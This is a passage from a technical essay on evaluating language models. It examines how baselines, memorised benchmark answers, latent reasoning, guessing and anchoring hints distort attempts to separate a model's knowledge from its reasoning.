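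The baseline also affects conclusions about groups of models. Among eight series of models that differ in size, the gain on MATH-500 rose with size in seven when measured against requested answers, but in only four when measured against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones. Showing models five solved examples with only the answers appeared to lower accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when evaluators requested the answers and to raise it by 2.9 points when they forced them. The examples cut the share of long requested answers from 44% to 4%, so the apparent harm was probably largely because models stopped reasoning unasked.

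The experiment was repeated with six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion parameters. The order of the two models changed in nine of the 45 comparisons on the three benchmarks, again one in five. Size did not predict which models would reason without being asked. On GSM8K, the share of long answers was 41% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 27% for a related model with 8 billion, but about 0% for the largest Mistral model.

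Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model from Alibaba that still has a switch, was the most accurate model on both mathematics benchmarks. It answered 100 questions from each benchmark with the switch off. The fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, which the prompt supplies.

| Benchmark | Requested accuracy | Forced accuracy | Slow accuracy | Long requested answers | Gain over requested (points) | Gain over forced (points) |
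|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On HotpotQA, a "long" answer is one with more than 64 tokens. The judge read 80 of the model's long answers in mathematics and found a reasoning step in all of them. In a larger run on all 398 numeric MATH-500 problems, under eight templates, a chain of thought added 2.7 points to the requested baseline and 16.0 to the forced baseline. A reader who saw only the 2.7-point gain might conclude that this model hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

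### Correcting for long answers

Anyone who has forced answers and the lengths of the requested ones can estimate how far apart the two gains should be. Let $w$ be the share of requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as slow answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then requested accuracy is approximately a weighted average of the two:

$$A_{\text{requested}} \approx w\,A_{\text{slow}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{forced}}$$

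Subtracting both sides from slow accuracy gives:

$$A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{requested}} \approx (1-w)\,(A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{forced}})$$

So when the evaluator merely requests the direct answer, a model's gain shrinks to $1-w$ of its full size. In the larger run, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7. Reasoning in the baseline therefore explains nearly all of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0.

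The estimate is rougher for the panel, whose long requested answers scored well below slow accuracy. It also assumes that a chain of thought would help as much on the questions a model answers briefly as on the others, although models tend to answer harder questions at length. The correction still removed most of the disagreement on MATH-500. Forced gains ordered 84 of the 406 pairs differently from requested gains, while corrected gains ordered only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number of such pairs from 83 to 48.

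Ariel and colleagues held HotpotQA back until they had finished their other analyses, and the correction failed on it. Many of its answers are long names, which can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning, and the judge found reasoning in only 20% of the long answers. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens, the length they allowed for forced answers on this benchmark, didn't help because only 13% of the answers with reasoning were that long.

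Another reason is that the correction multiplies the forced gain by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink a loss but can't turn it into a gain. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.9 points over requested answers but −1.3 over forced ones. With the 16-token threshold, corrected gains put 88 pairs in the wrong order, four more than uncorrected gains did.

### The case for each baseline

The requested baseline matches how people use models. Someone who wants a short answer asks for one, and if the model works through the problem anyway, the user gets the benefit and pays for the tokens. Ariel and colleagues imagine a team that has the budget for a chain of thought on only a third of its models and will ask the others for the final answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains yielded 13.1 points less gain per chosen model than choosing by requested gains. Choosing by requested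 gains and then deploying with forced answers lost 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split its trial between the two baselines.

A request for the answer alone is also a suitable baseline for testing whether it's still worth telling a model to think step by step. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 2: The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. According to Ariel and colleagues, they compared a chain-of-thought prompt with that request and with the bare question, using 25 trials per question. The chain-of-thought prompt helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

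This is useful advice about prompts, but it doesn't show that written reasoning has become less valuable. A model that reasons unasked does so with or without the extra instruction, so the difference between its scores measures only what the instruction adds. The requested baseline may also partly explain why the less capable models seemed to benefit most. In Ariel and colleagues' panel, it reduced the measured gains of models that reasoned unasked and understated the advantage of stronger models.

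The forced baseline is better for measuring what written reasoning contributes, because it leaves no room for any, but starting the answer for a model can change what it answers. Qwen3.6 35B gave long requested answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so the two baselines should have given similar scores. Instead, it got 36.2% right on request and 50.7% when the evaluators started its reply with an open answer box. A larger Qwen3.5 model, with about 125 billion parameters, almost never gave a long answer on GSM8K, yet scored 40.2% on request and 51.2% when forced. Written reasoning can't explain gaps this large, because both sets of answers contain hardly any. Perhaps an open answer box resembles the worked solutions in the training data more than a bare reply does.

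Forcing can also lower scores by producing answers in forms the scorer doesn't accept. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 9-billion-parameter Mistral model got 17.8% of its forced answers right when the scorer required the prescribed format, and 48.5% when it also accepted right answers in other forms. Restricted decoding, which limits answers to the permitted options, avoids this problem. When Ariel and colleagues used it for the forced answers on BIG-Bench Hard, the two baselines still ordered 21% of pairs differently, so badly formatted answers were not the main reason for the disagreement.

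### Written reasoning counted as knowledge

The fast prompt that Yang and colleagues used demands exactly one letter but does not enforce this, so their measure of knowledge retrieval is a requested baseline. If a model reasons in writing before it gives the letter, and the scorer accepts the reply, that reasoning counts as knowledge. The table for Qwen4-Max shows how much this can matter. On MATH-500, the definitions would give it 95.5 points of knowledge and 3.3 of reasoning with requested answers, but 83.9 and 15.0 with forced ones.

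The measured reasoning gain depends on how the scorer treats a fast reply of more than one letter. Neither the preprint nor the AAAI version gives a rule for such replies or reports how many there were. A scorer that searched the whole reply for the chosen letter would count an answer reached through written reasoning as knowledge. An exact comparison with the answer key would mark the same reply wrong, which would inflate the reasoning gain.

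Rejecting answers for their format can greatly inflate the apparent gain from reasoning. On GSM8K, the Qwen3.5 model with 125 billion parameters usually gave its requested answers without the prescribed box. Under strict scoring, its requested accuracy was 11.4% and its gain from a chain of thought was 85.4 points. When the scorer accepted unboxed answers, requested accuracy rose to 40.2% and the gain fell to 56.8 points, so the missing boxes accounted for almost 29 points of the apparent gain.

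Yang and colleagues' results limit how many of their fast answers can have contained written reasoning. On high-school mathematics, Qwen 7B was right 47% of the time when answering fast and 85% when answering slowly. If the scorer accepted longer replies, a share $w$ of the fast answers might have contained reasoning and been right 85% of the time, while the rest were guesses, right 25% of the time. Then $0.85w + 0.25(1-w) = 0.47$, which makes $w$ about 37%. The true share was probably much lower, since a model that answers at once usually does better than guessing. Even QwQ 32B, which reasons at length by default, scored 22.7 points higher in mathematics when answering slowly, so it can't have reasoned fully before all of its fast answers.

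The large gains in mathematics are therefore real, and if anything underestimated, unless the scorer rejected many correct replies for their format. Comparisons between models whose gains differ by only a few points are less reliable, because one model may have followed the one-letter rule more often than another. Yang and colleagues could check this by reporting the lengths of the fast replies, as they did for the slow ones. They could also have avoided the problem by using the probabilities of the four letters, since all their models have open weights. That method would still not exclude reasoning that a model does without writing it down.

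Repeating the method on newer models would be riskier. Lei and colleagues show an MMLU question on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a large Qwen3 model both wrote about the question before answering, even though they were asked for only the final option. If a flagship model's reasoning cannot be switched off, even a one-letter reply may follow a long chain of thought in the thinking block. Fast and slow accuracy would then be nearly the same, and the method would attribute almost everything the model got right to knowledge.

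## Whether a fast answer is only retrieval

Suppose an evaluator does get a direct answer, with no written reasoning before it. Fast accuracy would still measure knowledge only if the model had done nothing but retrieve. Yang and colleagues build this premise into their formula for the fast answer:

$$y_{\text{fast}} = \arg\max P(y \mid x;\ C_{\text{knowledge}})$$

The fast answer is the $y$ that is most probable given the question $x$ and the model's knowledge. Only the formula for the slow answer includes a term for reasoning. If a fast answer is only retrieval, a model's fast accuracy on a set of questions can't change while its knowledge stays the same. On questions whose answers the model can't have stored, its fast answers should be no more accurate than guessing.

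### How much one pass can compute

The best argument for the premise is that a fast answer must come from a single pass through a fixed number of layers, such as 28 in Qwen2.5 7B or 64 in Qwen2.5 32B. If a problem requires more sequential steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it without writing out intermediate steps, however much knowledge it has stored.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved a version of this limit in 2024. Their theorem, which Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, takes as a starting point, is about composing functions, which means feeding the result of one lookup into the next. Let $L$ be the number of layers and $H$ the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another). Each head handles lists of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits per number, and the prompt is $n$ tokens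 long. One pass can't compose $L$ functions in sequence whenever

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The right side grows so slowly that the prompt would need more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens to reach that value, while a benchmark question has at most a few thousand. So the theorem proves that a limit exists but does not locate it for any real question.

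Kurtulush looked for the limit by experiment. Three open models answered 800 problems from GSM8K and 800 from MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. They answered once with a chain of thought and once directly, with a cap of 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. The results for Qwen2.5 32B, sorted by the estimated number of steps in each problem, were:

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain of thought | MATH, direct | MATH, chain of thought |
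|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

With a chain of thought, the number of steps hardly matters. Without one, accuracy falls steeply, as it should if a single pass has room for only a few steps. (The 7.1% is one right answer out of 14.)

Still, a fast answer seems able to include a few steps of reasoning. The model got over half of the two- and three-step GSM8K problems right, and a model that could only look things up should have failed on most of them. However, the model may have written out some of the steps, since a short sum fits into 32 tokens, and it may have seen the problems before.

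### Memorised problems and eliminated options

Yang and colleagues' own data raise the same puzzle. Llama 70B, told to reply with one letter, correctly answered 78% of MMLU's 378 elementary mathematics questions, where guessing gives 25%. With a chain of thought it scored 93%. The answers to most school problems would be written down only next to the problems themselves. If a fast answer is only retrieval, the model could have scored 78% only by memorising the test or by spotting the right options without solving the problems.

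Memorisation is a serious possibility with public benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without written reasoning on MATH and on past papers of two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. Its accuracy was unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. A model that was solving them would fail more often on the harder ones, so it had probably memorised many of the answers. Scores like these do come from retrieval, but of test answers rather than mathematical knowledge. Memorised answers may also account for part of the 83.9% that Qwen4-Max scored on MATH-500 with forced answers.

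Smaller models seem to rely on memory much less. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K experiment with GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of the problems but changes the names and numbers. Direct accuracy, measured without a chain of thought, went from 23.1% to 19.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 13.8% to 14.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.9% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. Kurtulush concludes that memorised problems don't explain the results, which looks right for the two smaller models. But the 32B model lost 9.5 points in direct accuracy and only 3.6 with a chain of thought, so up to a quarter of its direct score on GSM8K may have come from having seen the problems. Yang and colleagues didn't run this check on Llama 70B, which is larger still.

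On multiple-choice questions, a model can sometimes reject an option because it has the wrong sign or is far too large. But if Llama 70B had always eliminated two of the four options and then guessed, it would have scored 50%. To reach 78%, it would still have needed the actual answer to 56% of the questions. Besides, estimating the size of a result is itself a rough calculation. On GSM8K, which has no options to eliminate, the 29 models that Ariel and colleagues tested still averaged about 24% with forced answers.

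Fast answers follow superficial cues when the prompt supplies them. Yang and colleagues added a misleading hint to each mathematics question, saying that a certain wrong option seemed correct. The fast accuracy of Qwen 1.5B fell from 39% to 8%, far below chance, so the model must often have just repeated the hint. Its weights, and hence its knowledge, were the same in both runs. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that retrieval is easily disturbed, but it also means that fast accuracy depends on more than what a model knows.

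### Arithmetic that no model can have stored

Freshly generated problems avoid most of these doubts. Greenblatt had a program write 3,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is (77 − (−56)) − (−65 − ⌊(−35 × 23) / 30⌋ × (−68)), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and its answer is 2,034. Six numbers from this range can be combined in more than 60 trillion ways, even without counting the choice of operations, so practically none of the expressions can have appeared in training with its answer.

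Greenblatt's prompt included ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only the number. For the Anthropic models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:". The table shows accuracy when the problem appeared once in the prompt and when it appeared ten times.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
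| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Each step might be a lookup, as a defender of the premise could argue, and a model may well have stored the product of 35 and 23. But the model also has to keep each result and use it to decide what to look up next, which people call calculating. If a series of dependent lookups counts as retrieval, so does most of a chain of thought.

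The right-hand column of the table is just as hard to reconcile with the premise. Stating the problem ten times adds no information and doesn't change the weights, yet it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 13 points. Under Yang and colleagues' definitions, that gain would be an increase in the model's knowledge of arithmetic. Repetition probably helps because the network can do part of the work at each position in the text, so a longer prompt allows more parallel computation, though it adds no layers. Even meaningless filler before the answer can help. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) reports that filler raised a small model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points.

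Greenblatt also put together 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and obscure Hungarian ones. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). Opus 4.5 solved it without writing out any steps. It solved 45.2% of the whole set this way, and 51.2% when the prompt repeated the problem five times, compared with 90.6% when it could reason at length. Haiku 3 solved 9.7%. Some of the problems may have been in the training data, but Opus 4.5's success rate fell smoothly as difficulty rose, which it had not done on the famous competitions.

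### Combining two stored facts

In latent reasoning, a model works out intermediate steps inside the network without writing them. Researchers usually test for it with two-hop questions, which join two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where Roger Federer was born?" The model has to get from Federer to Switzerland and from Switzerland to Bern. Both facts are surely in its weights, but "Switzerland" has to be available inside the network before the second lookup can begin.

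Press and colleagues introduced a measure for this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts. In the GPT-3 models, the gap didn't shrink with size, because larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes later studies of the networks' internals, which found that a model had often retrieved the intermediate answer (Switzerland, in the example) but its higher layers didn't use it.

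However, a right answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model took two steps. If the question is about Frédéric Chopin, the answer is Warsaw, where he grew up, and countless texts mention him and the city together. A model could get from the name to the city by association, without first identifying Poland. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Sohee Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such cases by removing questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions a model could get right by guessing a common answer. On the remaining questions, the best models successfully combined facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. So latent reasoning exists, but a model that can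 do it with one type of fact may fail almost completely with another.

Invented facts rule out such associations. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up but could succeed when one was made up and the other real. These successes are hard to explain without an intermediate step, since no text could have linked an invented person to the final answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because a fact learned in a short extra round of training may be less usable than one seen many times in pretraining.

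Greenblatt's 2026 dataset returned to real facts but combined them in ways that rarely appear in text. A typical two-hop question is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The templates allow so many answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the combined questions with a chain of thought, so missing knowledge can explain few of its failures without a chain of thought. In the runs below, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

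| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Without the counting, Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did clearly better than chance with four hops.

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question about the day of the month on which a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born, where the year of the prize was given as 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on 7 November. It is hard to imagine a text that would have taught a model to link lanthanum with the number 7 in this way. The model could have guessed this one answer, but it got a third of the questions right, which is too many to be lucky guesses.

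The Gemini figures call for some caution because the model's reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the reply for the model and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but the service that relayed the replies might have omitted reasoning that did take place. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%, and cites the model's failure on four-hop questions as evidence against it. The Anthropic results don't have this problem and are also well above the guessing rate.

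Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions. Since it could recall nearly all the single facts, its compositionality gap must have been more than two thirds. The difficulty seems to be doing the lookups in sequence, because the same model did far better when it could do them in parallel. Asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and a person's age at death, it was right 85.7% of the time with the question repeated five times. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was that sum, it was right 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%. With filler, it was also right in 80% of attempts at the Euler question that Opus 4.5 got wrong.

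Recalling facts from the weights may be a bigger obstacle for a model than chaining them. In another test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need, such as a list of years and prize winners, so that it only had to match entries. With the tables and the question repeated, it made no mistakes on two-hop and three-hop questions and answered more than 75% of four-hop questions correctly. Fast accuracy on this test would still be counted as knowledge retrieval, even though the prompt contained every fact and a right answer required no stored knowledge beyond the ability to read.

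Models acquire this ability late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used about the simplest two-hop task possible. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. No model of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of ordinary text, reliably beat that. The largest were starting to, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Commercial models train on much more text, but the result makes it plausible that the fast answers of small or lightly trained models involve little latent chaining. Yang and colleagues' premise may be roughly true of such models.

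Even when a model combines facts, it may not do so in the order a person would write them down. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the view that a network completes one hop in its earlier layers and the next in later ones, and describes cases in which a model recalls the later fact directly, in a way that resembles intuition. These cases are hard to classify as either latent reasoning or association. But neither amounts to looking up a stored answer to the question, so they don't support the premise that a fast answer is only retrieval.

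### What fast accuracy is made of

A right fast answer can therefore come about in at least four ways. The model may recall the answer, whether as a fact about the world or as the solution to a test question it has seen. It may compute the answer inside the network, follow a shortcut such as an association or a telling option, or guess. Fast accuracy adds up the questions that the model gets right in each way:

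$$A_{\text{fast}} = a_{\text{recall}} + a_{\text{latent}} + a_{\text{shortcut}} + a_{\text{guess}}$$

An evaluator sees only the total score. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, one model might recall 42 answers, compute 2, find 4 by shortcuts, and guess on the other 52, getting 13 of them right. Another might recall 30 and compute 14, but otherwise do the same. Both would score 61%, and the method would credit them with equal knowledge, although the first recalls 40% more answers. In practice the categories also overlap, because a model may half remember an answer and half work it out.

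The proportions are likely to change from one generation of models to the next. The clearest sign is in the arithmetic results, where OpenAI's models went from 6.7% (GPT-3.5) to 25.0% (GPT-5.2) on problems that none of them can have stored. On ordinary benchmarks, the same growth in latent computation would look like growth in knowledge. The growth is also too uneven to correct for by release date. GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4.1 when the prompt stated the problem once (15.7% against 15.8%), and Opus 4 was better than its successor at combining facts. Memorised answers can also become more common, because the longer a benchmark has been public, the more copies of it there are for the next model to train on.

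The mistakes in models' fast answers have also changed over time. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave OpenAI's models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, even when the researchers kept them from writing out any reasoning. Perhaps these models had learned to do the small calculation at once, or perhaps their training data contained so many puzzles of this type that the right answer had become the familiar one. In either case, an immediate answer from a 2023 model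 came from a different mixture of retrieval and calculation than one from a 2020 model.

This affects the finding that larger models mainly gain knowledge. On elementary mathematics, the fast accuracy of the Llama models rose from 47% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 70 billion, which the method counts as a gain of 31 points in knowledge. But the 8B model got 84% of the same questions right with a chain of thought, so it must have had most of the knowledge they require. The 70B model probably did in one pass much of the reasoning that the 8B model had to write out, unless it had memorised more of the test.

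## Whether slow thinking revises the fast answer

Yang and colleagues also assume that slow thinking starts from the fast answer and adjusts it. Their formula for the slow answer includes the fast one:

$$y_{\text{slow}} = \arg\max P(y \mid y_{\text{fast}}, x;\ C_{\text{knowledge}}, C_{\text{reasoning}})$$

It differs from the formula for the fast answer in two terms: the fast answer itself and the model's reasoning.

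The experiment doesn't follow this formula, because Yang and colleagues ran the two prompts separately. The slow prompt contains only instructions and the question, so the model had no access to its fast answer. The instructions include revisiting "previous steps", but these are steps in the same chain of thought. In the sample slow answer about professors and courses, the model names option A in the last line rather than starting with a letter and then checking it.

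Even when no first answer appears in the text, the model may already favour one option by the time it has read the question, and the chain of thought may then confirm or overturn it. But the experiment records only the letter the model outputs in the fast run. Because the two prompts are worded differently, that letter need not be the option the model favours at the start of the slow run.

"Correction" therefore means only that the fast answer was wrong and the slow answer was right, and "overthinking" means the reverse. A question may count as corrected because the chain of thought overturned a wrong first answer, because the model had no first answer and the chain produced the only one, or because the model guessed both times and happened to be right the second time.

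### How many changes guessing would produce

A simple calculation, which Yang and colleagues did not make, gives an idea of how much luck could matter. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and gets these right in both modes. On the rest, it picks one of the four options at random, and picks again in slow mode. Its fast accuracy is then:

$$A_{\text{fast}} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

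A guessed answer goes from right to wrong with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and from wrong to right with the same probability. Llama 1B's fast accuracy was 35.1%, so $k$ is about 13.5%. It would be guessing on the other 86.5% of questions, and 3/16 of that is 16.2 points in each direction. The reported figures are 17.9 points corrected and 17.3 lost. For Qwen 7B, the calculation gives 8.0 points in each direction, compared with the reported 11.8 corrected and 7.7 lost. A model that did no reasoning could therefore produce most of Llama 1B's changes in both directions and all of Qwen 7B's losses.

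The calculation also predicts a correction rate of 25% for every model, because a wrong fast answer always has one chance in four of becoming right. It predicts an overthinking rate of $(1-A_{\text{fast}})/(4A_{\text{fast}})$, which falls as accuracy rises because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of a more accurate model's right answers.

| Model | Overthinking rate, guessing | Overthinking rate, reported | Correction rate, guessing | Correction rate, reported |
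|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 46.2% | 52.6% | 25% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3B | 22.7% | 25.9% | 25% | 35.9% |
| Llama 8B | 16.5% | 17.3% | 25% | 40.0% |
| Llama 70B | 5.8% | 7.2% | 25% | 38.1% |

For 13 of the 15 models, the predicted overthinking rate is within four points of the reported one. Yang and colleagues took the steep fall in this rate as evidence that larger models are more prudent, but guessing alone would produce a 40-point fall between the smallest and largest Llama models, and the actual fall was 45 points. The correction rates are better evidence that slow mode helps. They exceed 25% in 14 of the 15 models, and QwQ 32B reaches 54.6%, far more than a second guess could achieve.

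If slow mode does better than guessing on the questions a model doesn't know, it should also turn fewer lucky guesses into wrong answers. Replacing the 25% in the calculation with the reported correction rates lowers the predicted overthinking rate to 10.1% for Qwen 7B and 4.8% for Llama 70B, compared with reported rates of 11.4% and 7.2%. Chains of thought that spoil a known answer could explain the remaining differences, but these are small.

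A real model may partly know an answer, which the calculation doesn't allow for. If it can rule out two options and guesses between the other two, its answer will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time and from wrong to right another quarter, each more often than the calculation assumes. If it tends to choose A whenever it is unsure, its fast and slow guesses will often match, so fewer answers will change. These models also didn't guess at random, because they ran at temperature 0 and would normally repeat their answers to identical prompts. "Guessing again" must therefore mean that a different prompt changes the model's choice between nearly equal options. The judge of the slow answers could return "Uncertain" when an answer was missing or unclear. If those were scored as wrong, some answers counted as overthinking may just have been unfinished.

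Repeated runs would replace these assumptions with a measurement. An evaluator could collect the fast answers twice, changing the order of the options or the wording of the instructions, and count how many change between right and wrong. If 7% of answers went from right to wrong between two fast runs, a loss of 7.7% between fast and slow would be little evidence of overthinking. Repeating the slow run would show how much the slow answers vary too. With 20 runs of each kind, the evaluator could also compare the probabilities of a correct answer on single questions. A question that a model gets right in 6 of 20 fast runs and 19 of 20 slow ones is a clear case of improvement, whichever answers the model gave in the first pair of runs.

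### Error bars for paired answers

Chance also affects the net gain, but less than one might think, because both modes answer the same questions. Hard questions lower both accuracies together, so their difference varies less than it would with two separate sets of questions. With $\delta_c$ and $\delta_o$ for the shares corrected and lost, the standard error of the gain is:

$$\text{SE}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\delta_c + \delta_o - \delta^2}{|D|}}$$

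For Qwen 7B on the 14,042 MMLU questions, the standard error of the gain is 0.37 points. Doubling it gives an approximate 95% interval of 4.0 ± 0.7 points for the gain. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different questions would widen the margin to 1.1 points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions that one mode got right and the other got wrong. It calculates how likely a split between corrections and losses at least as uneven as the observed one would be if both were equally likely. Qwen 7B had about 1,660 corrections and 1,080 losses, a split that chance would almost never produce. Gemma 9B had about 1,330 and 1,290, which chance could easily produce. So slow mode was better for Qwen 7B, while Gemma 9B's gain of 0.3 points may be due to chance. The test can't identify which of Qwen 7B's corrections were due to luck.

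The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, used it to compare Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained to write shorter chains of thought. A program draws 8,983 problems at random from the 8,983 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both models' results for each problem together. It then computes the difference in accuracy. The program repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The version with shorter chains scored 0.20 points lower, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.77 to +0.36.

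An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two accuracies are equal, so it can't alone support a claim that reasoning makes no difference in a subject. On the 279 competition problems in the set, the version with shorter chains solved three more than the original, but the interval ran from 10 fewer to 16 more. Lorup therefore also tested for equivalence by checking whether a 90% interval lay entirely within a margin of one, two or three percentage points. The full set passed with the one-point margin, but the competition problems failed even with the three-point margin.

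Making many comparisons at once produces false positives. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting an answer from an unfinished chain of thought, across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Of the 35 differences, 21 were significant when tested individually, and 17 remained so after Holm's correction, which requires the strongest evidence for the most extreme result and slightly less for each one after it. Yang and colleagues' table of gains by subject has 195 entries. Even if no gain were real, about ten would look significant at the usual 5% level.

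### A wrong hint

Yang and colleagues' misleading hints gave models something like a wrong first answer to overcome. Each hint was a sentence such as "The correct answer seems to be B", with the wrong option chosen at random. Psychologists call the pull of such initial information anchoring. All five Qwen models did worse in both modes, but the damage was smaller in slow mode:

| Model | Fast, no hint | Fast, wrong hint | Slow, no hint | Slow, wrong hint |
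|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 39% | 8% | 62% | 40% |
| Qwen 3B | 50% | 5% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen 7B | 57% | 26% | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen 14B | 67% | 48% | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen 32B | 76% | 50% | 90% | 83% |

With the misleading hint, the 3B model lost 45 points in fast mode and 14 in slow mode. Writing out a solution evidently protects against a bad hint, since a model that calculates the answer relies less on the hint. The hint also raised the 3B model's gain from 26 to 57 points, so the definitions lead to the odd conclusion that misleading the model more than doubled its capability for reasoning.

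A hint is a poor substitute for a model's own first answer, though. These hints were always wrong, whereas the 32B model's own fast answers were right three times out of four. The hint also comes from the user, so a model may go along with it out of deference. And the slow run contains the same hint as the fast run, not the letter the model chose there, so the table compares two separate reactions to one misleading sentence.

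Models treat their own answers differently from other people's suggestions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then asked each question again. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others. It also included advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or offered no opinion.

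Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the researchers attributed the displayed answer to another model, the two rates were similar: 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Gemma also did not blindly copy the displayed answer. In a test with an obvious right answer (which of two numbers is even), it abandoned a wrong answer presented as its own 74.5% of the time and its actual answer 8.8% of the time.

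The runs without advice are the closest thing to the repeated-run control that Yang and colleagues' experiment lacks. Gemma never changed an answer it could see. When the answer was hidden, the averages imply that Gemma changed it about 12% of the time despite having no new information, though some of those changes came from random sampling because the temperature was 1. Gemma wrote no reasoning in either round, and a chain of thought might make it more willing to change an answer it can see. If it doesn't, a slow mode that actually started from the fast answer would show fewer corrections and fewer losses than two separate runs.

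### Asking people twice

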